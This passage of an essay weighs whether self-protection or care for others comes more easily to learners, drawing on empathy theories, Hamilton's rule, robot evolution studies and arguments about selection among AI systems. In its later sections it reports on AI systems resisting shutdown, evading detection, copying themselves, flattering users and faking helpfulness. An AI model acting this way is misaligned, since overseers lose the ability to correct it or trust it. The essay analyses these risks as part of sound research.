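In the toy version, seeing someone else's injury brings the learner no penalty, so its prediction of 5 is wrong. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the predicted penalty falls to about 1.7 after ten sightings and 0.6 after twenty. Meanwhile, its own injuries teach it to attribute the whole penalty of 10 to "it is my injury". Byrnes expects the correction in people to be even faster. He grants that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but doubts the mistake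 would last five minutes.

Byrnes accepts that the codes overlap. Some of the same neurons probably respond to tofu whoever is eating it, and he expects that overlap to last, but he denies that it keeps producing a motive. This also weakens Millidge's point about storage, because the learner can store one shared concept of being hurt and add a single feature for who is hurt.

Adults still cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach, which seems to be a counterexample. Byrnes answers that a needless cringe does almost no harm, while failing to cringe before a real blow could mean serious injury. He would accept 50 needless cringes for one that protected him, so a brain should correct this error only weakly. He also guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe. If so, spillover could persist in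 reflexes like this one but disappear from decisions about whether to give up a meal. In that case, the cringe is poor evidence that a robot would make sacrifices for the man it looks after.

### What Millidge concedes

Byrnes first raised the objection in the comments under Millidge's essay, with chocolate as the example instead of tofu. Millidge agreed that such correction happens a lot. He wrote that people lose empathy with age and experience and grow used to both pleasant and unpleasant sights. Byrnes had suggested that people might instead learn to turn their attention away because empathy is unpleasant. Millidge found this less likely, since people would then seek out the pleasant kind of empathy.

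In his essay and comments, Millidge proposed additional mechanisms to explain why empathy survives in other cases. The brain might pass the spillover signal to a region that classifies the other person as a friend or an enemy, and that region might then issue a real reward or penalty. The same signal could produce shared happiness for a friend and pleasure at a rival's misfortune. He also agreed with a commenter who thought that strong optimization would eliminate the spillover, and said spillover becomes less likely the more the learner's picture of itself differs from its picture of the other. He offered spillover as a "hook", a small amount of caring that designers could strengthen through training before it fades. He also suggested limiting how hard a system optimizes, for instance by penalizing it for straying too far from human behavior.

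The commenter who raised strong optimization also noticed that spillover could make things worse. A learner that sees Millidge enjoying chocolate may conclude that getting the chocolate for itself would be good. If there is only one bar, the two will compete for it.

Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect plain spillover to fade with enough learning, and both think human concern lasts because the brain turns the signal into something more durable. They differ mainly on how much concern for others an AI would develop without deliberate design. Byrnes has the better argument here, because any method that makes a learner better at predicting its own reward also removes the spillover. Some researchers have tried to preserve the spillover by training models to represent themselves and others in similar ways.

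### Generalizing before the reward

Byrnes himself thinks the concern lasts because the brain does some of its generalizing before it computes the reward. His example in *Social drives 1* is a spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in view and connect it to a penalty. They can't build one for a spider that you know is behind the sofa, although it is just as dangerous.

If the value function were the only part that generalized, your fear of the hidden spider would fade as your pleasure in Ahmed's tofu did. Each time you closed your eyes, the penalty would stop, and eventually you would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes therefore places another learner in front of the reward function. It learns which thoughts tend to come with the detector's signal, and its predictions can trigger the penalty by themselves. The thought of the spider behind the sofa then brings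 a real penalty, so the value function's prediction is accurate and isn't corrected.

This works only if the new learner keeps its prediction when no spider comes into view. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), also by Byrnes, proposes that the brain switches learning on and off. The predictor learns while you are attending to what is in front of you. When you imagine or remember something, it still makes predictions but receives no corrections.

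Goslings may be a simple case of the same mechanism. They follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes speculates that a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours, and that the error signal then stays at zero permanently. The attachment would last because no later experience could correct it, even if the object was not the mother.

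An AI designer who used this method would face the same trade-off. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* that a system will end up exploiting errors in its reward function if it keeps adjusting its desires to fit that function, but may stay attached to something its designer never intended if it stops. He says he has no elegant solution. The method is still relevant to the persistence reading of the claim, because it would let concern for others survive a lifetime of learning that never rewards it directly.

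### From spiders to sympathy

Before a fixed circuit can reward sympathy, it needs a signal of what another person feels. Byrnes thinks that spillover supplies this signal. Your brain has learned from your own experience to cringe at a blow to the stomach. When you see a stranger take such a blow, part of the same pattern becomes active and sends a weaker cringe signal down the same line. Because that line always means the same thing, a fixed circuit can respond to it without any information about who the stranger is or what happened. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", and thinks it is involved in envy and spite as much as in kindness.

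The circuit also has to distinguish the stranger's feelings from your own. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that when you attend to another person, the detectors for faces and voices send a signal that briefly disconnects the brain's model of feelings from your own body. Any feeling active at that moment therefore comes from your picture of the other person. Learning in the relevant predictor also stops. Otherwise, because your own stomach doesn't hurt, the predictor would gradually learn not to respond to the other person's pain.

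What happens next depends on how you regard the person. Byrnes's proposed circuit amounts roughly to this:

reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and importance reflects how much seems to be at stake for you. If a friend who matters to you is in pain, the product is negative and you want the pain to stop. If an enemy is in pain, the two negatives make the product positive and you enjoy it. Byrnes's *sympathy reward*, which makes people want their friends to be happy, is part of the friendly case. The formula resembles the coupling weight in Yoshida and Man's agents, except that the weight in Byrnes's formula varies from person to person and can be negative.

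It also leaves several ways for sympathy to fail. Besides looking away, you can avoid the penalty by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or by persuading yourself that they are fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, often because it makes them feel better. The circuit can also respond when nobody is suffering, as when a child worries about a teddy bear. It can respond only to feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, a brainstem circuit can't use that thought, because it can't represent a saxophone. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't respond to an old man who is still cheerful because he doesn't know his savings have been stolen.

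People sense their own pain but have to infer someone else's, which also makes the other person's pain easier to escape. You can leave the room to stop a friend's pain from bothering you, but that won't help with your own toothache. Painkillers can dull your own pain, though most people find it easier to look away from someone than to shut off their own pain. Concern for others may therefore need extra support to last, and Byrnes thinks some of it comes from wanting to be seen as compassionate.

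He is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the method for reading other people's feelings, and calls the specific circuit speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has found it in a brain. One of Millidge's commenters raised a further problem for a machine version. The care robot's predictors have learned about low charge and overheated motors, but it has never had a stomach ache, so the sight of a man in pain may match nothing in its own experience. Millidge replied that this depends on how the machine represents itself, which its training data would influence.

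Human evidence fits the idea that a motive to help is separate from knowledge of another's state, though knowledge helps too. *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality* reports an experiment in which people watched either distressing or neutral videos of others. The distressing videos, which induced empathy, produced a very large increase in generous decisions, and correctly inferring the other person's state of mind produced a medium increase. Yoshida and Man's agents gained almost nothing from observing a partner's need, but they had no prior concern for the partner, whereas most people who take part in experiments already have some concern for others.

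### Paying people to care

Byrnes's argument depends on Ahmed's meal never feeding you, but other people's good fortune often benefits you. Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, review evidence that rodents can perceive and share the positive states of others and prefer actions that promote them. They argue that this may have selfish benefits, partly because another animal's good state carries information. A relaxed rat, for example, may be a sign that no predator is near. Where that is true, a rat that feels better around contented rats isn't making an error, so learning won't remove the response.

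A team including the psychologists Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel deliberately created such a link. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell, and the participant gained or lost accordingly. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants and losses for others.

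The participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy in new scenes with the character, even without payment. They also worked harder to earn rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes they lost points if they chose the card the character would like. They were still more likely to choose that card, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

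Byrnes can point out that the participants' feelings depended on what they had been paid for. Both groups watched a character whose emotions resembled their own, so spillover from similar codes should have affected them equally and can't explain the difference between them. Millidge can point out that the participants learned to value happiness itself, rather than a particular smile or scene, since the feeling carried over to events for which they had never been paid. But those events were still in the character's life, and his theory requires generalization from the participant's own life to the character's, which the experiments didn't test.

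The gift cards are harder for Byrnes to explain, because participants who gave up points for a cartoon character look like people who are kind out of habit. He distinguishes people who are kind because it benefits them from people who are kind because of an innate drive. He rejects a third explanation, that people learn to be kind because it benefits them and then stay kind out of habit when it no longer does. He points out that as a child he had good reasons not to drive a car, but he readily dropped the habit once he was old enough. Adolescents are notorious for caring little about their parents' wellbeing even while they still depend on them.

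Byrnes could still reasonably answer that a habit that outlasts payment may not last long. With the learning rate in the toy example, 59% of a learned value would remain after five unpaid scenes. The value may not fall at all if participants understand that payment has ended, since they would no longer expect to be paid. A stronger test would be to keep showing them the character for weeks without payment and check whether their concern faded. Some participants may also have chosen the kinder card because they like to think of themselves as kind, which Byrnes would attribute to a drive for approval.

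The experiments compared people who gained from the character's happiness with people who lost from it, so part of the gap may come from the second group learning to care less. The participants were also adults who had been sympathizing with others all their lives. The experiments show that reward can direct concern toward a new target, but they don't show that it can produce concern in a system that has none.

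Saulin, Ting and colleagues, in *Connected in bad times and in good times*, also tested whether a social feeling lasts once its cause becomes rare. Women watched another person receive painful stimulation, often at first and then rarely, and rated how close they felt to that person. The closeness that had grown through empathy remained stable, which counts against the idea that social feelings vanish as soon as the experience that produced them stops. But feeling close to someone requires no sacrifice, so this is a weaker test than the gift card experiment.

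Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Against empathy-by-default*, thinks that a broader kind of personal benefit explains much of human morality. In a society with working laws, people rarely benefit from hurting others, and in his view they come to treat not hurting others as a moral principle rather than a practical tip. He thinks this is why they don't turn on each other as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes objects that using a bookmark and wearing shoes that fit are usually useful too, yet nobody feels it is wrong not to. He thinks people moralize the habits that matter to those they admire, because they have an innate drive to win admiration. Barnett accepted that only some useful habits become moral ones, and suggested that these are the ones that earn other people's trust.

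If Barnett is right, an AI developer could do much to make a system behave well by ensuring that it benefits only when people do. Byrnes's view implies that the system would behave well only until that arrangement changed, unless the developer also built in something like the drive for approval.

### Learning to match feelings

Some psychologists think that even the automatic part of empathy, catching another's feeling before thinking about it, comes from a kind of learning they call *learned matching*. A baby who cries feels distress and hears crying at the same moment, so the two become linked, and later the sound of another baby's crying can cause distress. Parents who copy a baby's expressions help to link the sight of a smile with the feeling behind it. Events that make everyone in the room laugh or jump at once help to form similar links. Slower, more deliberate processes then interpret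 the feeling and determine whether it turns into compassion, envy or something crueler.

Studies of animals, infants, adults and robots offer some support for this account, which challenges both Millidge and Byrnes. It suggests that the link between "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" comes from having experienced the two together, so Millidge can't assume that similar codes will produce it in a machine with different experiences. It also suggests that the brain needs less innate machinery for catching others' feelings than Byrnes proposes, though his circuit must also turn a caught feeling into a reward. And it implies that empathy is easy to redirect or break, because new experience can undo what earlier experience built, whereas feeling pain from one's own burned hand doesn't depend on this kind of learning.

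Yoshida and Man built something similar into their simulated agents. Each agent's energy level produced an expression, a list of five numbers that others could observe. By comparing its own expressions with its own energy, an agent learned to infer energy from expression, and then applied the same rule to its partner. As the agents got better at this, those whose drives were coupled to their partner's learned to help. The method works because every agent in the simulation turns energy into expression by the same formula. The care robot and the old man share no such formula, because the robot doesn't wince when its battery is low.

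## How natural selection produced self-defense and care for others

Nearly every organism defends itself, while costly help for others is much less common. Writers who expect selfish AI often start from this pattern.

Self-protection is easy to explain by natural selection. A mouse that a cat kills will have no more pups, so any inherited tendency that makes mice flee sooner tends to spread. This tendency helps a mouse even if other mice don't cooperate. Self-protection can also develop in small steps, because a mouse that freezes slightly sooner than its neighbors benefits even if it is still fairly easy to catch.

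However, natural selection favors survival only as a means to reproduction. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) mentions chain-forming bacteria in which roughly every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such sacrifices can spread. Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers help others:

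1. Helping costs the helper C offspring that it would otherwise have had.
2. The recipient has B extra offspring as a result.
3. The recipient carries the same gene with probability r, called their relatedness.
4. So each act of help takes C offspring away from a carrier and adds, on average, r × B offspring to a carrier.
5. A carrier's offspring are equally likely to inherit the gene whether the carrier is the helper or the recipient. The gene therefore becomes more common if rB > C.

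For full siblings, r is 1/2. If you carry a rare gene, you almost certainly got it from just one of your parents, who had a one in two chance of passing it to your sister as well. For a cousin to share the gene, you must have got it from the parent on the cousin's side, your aunt must have inherited it too, and she must have passed it on. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so r is 1/8.

Suppose a bird can give up one chick of its own to help another bird raise three more. If the other bird is its sister, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so the gene for helping spreads. If the other bird is a cousin, rB is only 0.375 and the gene dies out. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for the gene to spread. If the other bird is unrelated, r is zero, so no number of extra chicks would be enough.

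Self-protection fits the same formula. An animal is certain to carry its own genes, so r is 1, and selection favors protecting itself whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Selection in effect gives a sibling's welfare a weight of one half and a cousin's one eighth, much as the coupling weight does in Yoshida and Man's agents, but it gives the animal's own welfare full weight. This is the clearest evolutionary reason to expect an asymmetry. Helping others can still evolve, and it isn't strange when it does, but it has to meet a stricter condition.

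Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient of help is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population. This is different from the share of DNA that two animals have in common. Any two people share more than 99% of their DNA, but a gene that everybody carries can't become more common by making its carriers help each other.

A gene for dying to save siblings also can't spread unless some carriers never have to make that sacrifice. If every carrier died to save four younger siblings, rB would be 2 (r = 1/2, B = 4), which exceeds the cost of 1, but the gene would still vanish because no carrier would live long enough to breed.

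Biologists have seldom tested the rule with real numbers because it is hard to count the offspring that a wild animal gave up. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that hardly anyone had done so in vertebrates that help to raise each other's young. In the small birds they studied, feeding another pair's chicks lowered a helper's own chances of survival.

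Researchers also dispute what the rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the most general version holds for every case of natural selection, including cases where r is zero or where carriers of a gene find each other without being family. A formula that always holds may describe the outcome without identifying its cause. To test the rule well, researchers therefore have to set r, B and C in advance and see whether altruism appears where the rule predicts.

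### Robots that evolved to share

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, ran such a test with simulated robots, modeled on a real one a few centimeters long with two wheels and six sensors. Eight robots shared an arena with eight food items, which they had to push to a white wall. Each time a robot delivered an item, it either kept the reward or gave it up, in which case the other seven split a reward.

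A small neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. One of the network's three outputs determined whether the robot shared. The genes started out random, so the first robots moved aimlessly and shared about half of what they happened to deliver. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. Over 500 generations, robots with more reward were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutation and mixing.

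The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots. Relatedness was 0 in a group of eight unrelated robots and 1 in a group of eight clones. For values in between, the researchers mixed clones of different robots. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, the chance that a robot and a random groupmate are clones of each other is 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.75. Six clones and two different outsiders gave about 0.54, and three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third gave about 0.25. The researchers set the cost and benefit by changing the size of the rewards for keeping and sharing. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each combination 20 times.

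Sharing spread whenever r was greater than C/B, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When C/B was 0.01, robots shared nearly all their food at all four positive levels of relatedness and almost none when they were unrelated. When r equaled C/B, selection should favor neither behavior, and the robots kept sharing about half their food on average. In those cases, individual populations came to differ widely in how much they shared, as expected if chance determined the outcome.

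The match is impressive because the robots violated several of the rule's assumptions. The rule is supposed to work best when each mutation has a small effect, but in one of the conditions that Waibel and colleagues checked, 45% of single mutations changed a robot's level of sharing by more than a quarter. The effects of many mutations also depended on the robot's other genes. The experiment was still an easier test of the rule than nature is, because the benefit of a shared item never depended on how generous the other robots were.

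The robots' starting point matters most for judging which drive is easier to instill. They began halfway between selfish and generous, and a single output determined which way they went. Under those conditions, selection produced generosity as readily as selfishness, depending only on r and C/B. The experiment therefore shows when selection favors help, but not how hard it is to build an animal that notices what another one needs and provides it.

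### Returning favors

Relatedness can't explain help between strangers. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such help can evolve if the recipient later returns the favor. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by C, a returned favor raises it by B, and the favor comes back with probability q, then helping raises the helper's fitness on average when qB > C. If C is 1 and B is 3, the favor has to come back more than a third of the time.

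For reciprocal help to evolve, animals have to meet repeatedly, and each must be able to benefit the other more than it harms itself. They also need to recognize partners, remember what they did and stop helping those who don't reciprocate. Trivers thought that long lives and stable groups would make this more likely, and that human gratitude, guilt and indignation might have evolved to regulate such exchanges.

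Biologists have found few clear cases of reciprocity outside our own species, although theory suggests it should be common. André and Nolfi (2016) investigated why in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot changed color, and its partner could free it five times faster than it could free itself, but helping took some of the partner's foraging time.

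Robots paired with clones evolved to help each other at about four times the rate that chance collisions would produce, while unrelated robots evolved to avoid each other. Even when unrelated robots had a memory of how often their partner had helped them, they still hardly helped after 2,000 generations, and the little help they gave didn't depend on the memory.

André and Nolfi showed that the robots could reciprocate and could benefit from it. They bred reciprocators by rewarding robots for helping when the memory signal was high and penalizing them for helping when it was low. When they kept adding these reciprocators to ordinary populations, the trait persisted and helping became fairly common. Reciprocity didn't evolve unaided because the closest reciprocator they found was 15 mutations away from a selfish robot, and the steps in between were harmful. Some of the intermediate robots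 were so attracted to their partners that they didn't eat, while others bumped into their partners and got stuck.

Starting with robots that always helped didn't solve the problem. Selection removed the helping before the robots could learn to make it conditional.

This result supports the emergence reading of the claim better than Hamilton's rule does. A slightly better ability to avoid danger helps immediately, whatever the neighbors are like, while a slightly better ability to reciprocate helps only if others already reciprocate. But the breeding experiment also shows that someone who can reward the finished behavior directly can produce a trait that natural selection never produced on its own.

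### Care built from older parts

Hamilton's rule can explain why animals help others, but not what they feel when helping. Natural selection has to build on traits that animals already have. In 2013, the psychologist Stephanie Preston argued that human altruism evolved from the brain systems for looking after offspring.

Care plausibly began with offspring because helping them easily satisfies rB > C. A parent's relatedness to its young is 1/2, and a little milk and warmth can keep a helpless newborn alive. Preston relied heavily on research with rats. A female that has never given birth usually avoids pups at first, but after several days with them she starts to carry strays back to the nest. The hormones of pregnancy and birth make mothers do this almost at once. Preston thinks people have a similar balance between avoiding and approaching, and that they are most likely to rush to a stranger's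 aid when the stranger, like an infant, is helpless, distressed and in urgent need of something they know how to provide.

This would explain why care extends so far beyond the family. A person who responds to any small creature's cry will sometimes look after somebody else's child, or a puppy. As long as most of the infants within earshot were relatives, the response could still help spread the carer's genes on average, and there was little selection pressure to make it more precise.

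In 2008, the primatologist Frans de Waal compared empathy to a Russian doll. The innermost layer is the automatic catching of another's feeling. The next is concern, in which one animal takes in another's situation and tries to comfort it. Some researchers see concern in rats that free a trapped companion, though the rats' motives are in dispute. The outermost layer is the ability to take another's perspective, which lets a helper give the specific help the other needs. De Waal held that the outer layers depend on the innermost one, which is also the oldest and the most widespread among mammals.

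In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues reported brain scans of women who either received a painful shock or saw a signal that their partner was receiving one. Two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, became active in both cases. Areas that register the location and physical quality of pain responded only to the women's own shocks. These results seemed to show that the brain represents other people's pain using the processes that make a person's own pain unpleasant.

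But both regions respond to many things besides pain, so activity in the same place needn't mean the same process. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found one pattern of brain activity that tracked people's own pain from heat and another that tracked their response to pictures of injured hands and feet. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of pain. In 2015, however, Markus Rütgen and colleagues found that a fake painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their empathy for someone else's, and that a drug blocking the brain's natural opioids prevented both effects. The two kinds of pain probably share some brain processes, but researchers haven't settled how much they overlap.

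De Waal's nested model is also open to question. Some people with psychopathic traits have cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, so the outermost layer can apparently work without much of the innermost one. Preston's account requires a long inference from rats to humans. A rival view is that our ancestors came to care about other adults because they depended on one another for food and defense.

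If Preston and de Waal are broadly right, concern for others evolved by reusing mechanisms that already served an animal's own body and its young. That would explain why self-protection came first, but it wouldn't show that a machine has to acquire the two drives in the same order, because a developer can reward a robot for helping somebody without first giving it a fear of injury.

### What carries over to machines

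Natural selection could shape motives only through genes, and the human genome has less than a gigabyte of data to specify an entire body, including a brain with roughly a hundred trillion connections. Inherited care therefore probably starts from crude detectors like the ones Byrnes describes. Developers, by contrast, can show a model millions of examples of what people need, in the words people use, and correct its mistakes. The rarity of broad altruism in nature is therefore weak evidence that developers can't produce it.

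Developers are more vulnerable to reward gaming than natural selection is, though, because an animal can't leave more descendants just by appearing to have them. Developers also lack the exact record of behavior that André and Nolfi's simulation supplied.

Selection also acts only on reproduction, while developers can choose what to reward. Hendrycks argues that this freedom won't last. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems already differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others. Companies and militaries under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever works best and give it more independence, so over time competition will shape AI systems more than anyone's intentions will.

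Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system aims to do so. For example, if one AI is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, the company is more likely to keep the second. Similarly, an AI that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes perform better.

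Hendrycks then argues that the mechanisms behind animal altruism won't protect people. Reciprocity would last only while humans had something to offer AIs, just as people rarely trade favors with ravens. Kin selection would make AIs favor each other over humans, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (Hendrycks states the condition for kin selection backwards, with the cost-benefit ratio above relatedness instead of below it, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this error.) Competition between groups would favor groups of AIs over mixed groups, unless the humans contributed something.

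Copies of the same model are like clones, with a relatedness (r) of 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection among models would favor a copy that accepts deletion whenever the other copies gain more than it loses. Such a system would protect its lineage but not necessarily itself, and could easily pass a shutdown test if it had evidence that other copies would keep running.

### Breeding or going wild

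Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but think these conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and have some idea of what each change will do. This is closer to dog breeding, in which breeders can select for docility.

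Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems. If a model deceives its users, its developer usually retrains it, so deception doesn't help it spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of selfish, and that the danger is sycophancy, in which a model confirms whatever its users already believe.

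The market may select against openly selfish AI without selecting for AI that cares about people. Sycophancy fits this pattern, since a model that flatters a deluded man isn't dominating him, but it isn't looking after him either. Hendrycks had already listed both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that would help an AI spread.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take an intermediate position in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in the open without people directing it. They doubt that breeding is as safe as the comparison with farm animals suggests. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains in a summary titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that breeders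 made animals easier to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which makes it better at escaping control. The institute adds that any imperfect attempt to limit reproduction favors the systems that get around it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This isn't a very good comparison, because a chess program can act only on the board. He has a better answer to Müller and colleagues, who had pointed out that once developers release a model, thousands of users can modify it for their own purposes, some of them harmful. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and their differing tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one selfish kind. A criminal who adapts a model for fraud is still choosing its traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes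 to be addictive.

The two sides agree that AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, but disagree about how near that is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and have broken into other computers to do so. They also warn that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry expects escaped systems to be hard to eradicate, but compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades.

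### Selection on language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for both sides. The experiment used populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents attempted a hard arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were randomly rewritten versions of the most profitable agents' prompts. No agent knew the rules or received feedback.

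One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. Accuracy fell to 10%, because agents survived by not showing their work. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In a third condition, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs the rise could have been chance. Random rewriting therefore can't explain the fall in the second market.

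The experiment supports Boudry because the same model evolved in opposite directions depending on what the market paid for. But agents also evolved to give wrong answers that nobody had asked for, which supports Hendrycks. Pilgrim and colleagues say that these cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. Real customers would stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they may not notice bad answers to questions that are harder to check. Neither market rewarded self-protection or kindness, so the experiment can't show which would evolve more easily.

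*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in which humans still decide which systems get computing power, but the systems design their own successors. Whether that control is enough to favor helpful systems depends on how well people can recognize them.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can spend resources on helping people or put everything into copying themselves. In the model, making people better off doesn't by itself give the helpful systems an advantage, because a richer human population benefits the unhelpful ones too. Helping can spread if people favor the systems that helped them, for instance by restoring those systems first after a failure that hits many copies at once.

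For such rewards they find a condition like Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgment in place of relatedness. In a simple version, suppose a system loses 2 units by helping, and people give 10 units to each system they judge helpful. If they reward 80% of the helpful systems and 20% of the others, helping raises a system's expected reward by 6 units, more than the 2 it loses, so selection favors helping. If they reward 55% and 45%, helping raises the expected reward by only 1 unit, and selection favors the systems that don't help.

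Punishing unhelpful systems more severely doesn't necessarily solve this. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge imperfectly, strong penalties can make faking or evasion a better strategy than helping. Judging accurately also takes effort, and people who leave it to others still get most of the benefits, so the habit of judging may die out. Once AI systems can restore themselves well enough without people, selection no longer favors helping, even if people judge perfectly.

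## Whether people and animals learn faster for themselves

Natural selection gave people and rats their social drives, but each individual still has to learn which actions help whom. If people learn better for their own benefit, the difference should show when one person learns the same task once for themselves and once for someone else.

In the standard version, a participant sees two unfamiliar symbols and picks one. One symbol wins points three times in four and the other one time in four, but nobody tells the participant which. Each pair appears 16 times before a new pair replaces it. At the start of each block, the screen shows who will get money for the points: the participant, another person or no one.

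Researchers then fit a simple model to the choices. It assumes that the participant keeps an estimate, Q, of how well each symbol pays, and corrects it after every choice:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the part in brackets is the *prediction error*. The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the participant corrects on each trial. If Q starts at 0.5 and the symbol wins twice, Q rises to 0.6 and then 0.68 with α = 0.2, but only to 0.55 and then 0.595 with α = 0.1.

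Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016), gave people this task in a brain scanner. Participants had higher learning rates when they played for themselves than for the other person. *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) puts that gap at 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. Lockwood's more empathic participants learned faster for the other person than the less empathic ones did.

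*Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 adults aged 18 to 36 with 77 aged 60 to 80. The young adults again had higher learning rates for themselves than for a stranger, with an effect size r of 0.47 (0.5 is usually called large). For the older adults r was only 0.17, and the data were inconclusive about whether they had a gap. Their gap was smaller mainly because they learned more slowly for themselves than the young adults did, while both groups had similar learning rates for the stranger.

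The young adults also learned no faster for the stranger than for no one, and the evidence for no difference was about five times as strong as the evidence for a difference. The older adults learned faster for the stranger than for no one. Older adults who reported fewer psychopathic traits, such as a lack of guilt, tended to learn faster for the stranger.

### What the learning rate leaves out

The gap was less clear in how often people chose the better symbol. Across both age groups, Cutler and colleagues' participants chose it in 75% of trials for themselves, 72% for the stranger and 70% for no one. The difference between self and stranger was not statistically significant.

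A higher learning rate isn't always better, either. It makes the latest result count for more, so a learner with a very high rate will abandon a good symbol after one unlucky trial. In simulations of Cutler and colleagues' task, performance improved as the rate rose to about 0.55. Every participant's rate was below that, so a higher rate did help in their study. But *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that adolescents with more cognitive empathy did better when learning for others but had lower learning rates for them. They seem to have averaged over more trials.

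More recently, Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, tested 102 young adults in South Korea on a version of the task in which the better symbol sometimes switched. On average, participants still had higher learning rates and chose better for themselves than for another person. However, more than a third learned at least as fast for the other person.

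Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, gave the original task to 28 patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Compared with both other groups, the first group did worse when learning for another person, relative to learning for no one. They also lost some of the usual advantage when learning for themselves. Damage to one small part of this region, the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, specifically disrupted learning for others. In earlier scans, activity in the same part tracked prediction errors when another person stood to gain, but not when the participant did. Learning for others therefore seems to depend partly on separate brain mechanisms, which can be impaired on their own.

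All these experiments test how well people pursue goals they already have. A program that followed the update rule above would receive r = 1 for a win no matter who got the money, so it would learn equally fast for everyone. People learn more slowly for strangers because a stranger's gain matters less to them, a preference that evolution and upbringing had determined long before the experiment. The gap is therefore good evidence of how strongly adults care about a stranger's money, but poor evidence of how hard it would be to create concern for others in a learner that had none.

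### Working for someone else

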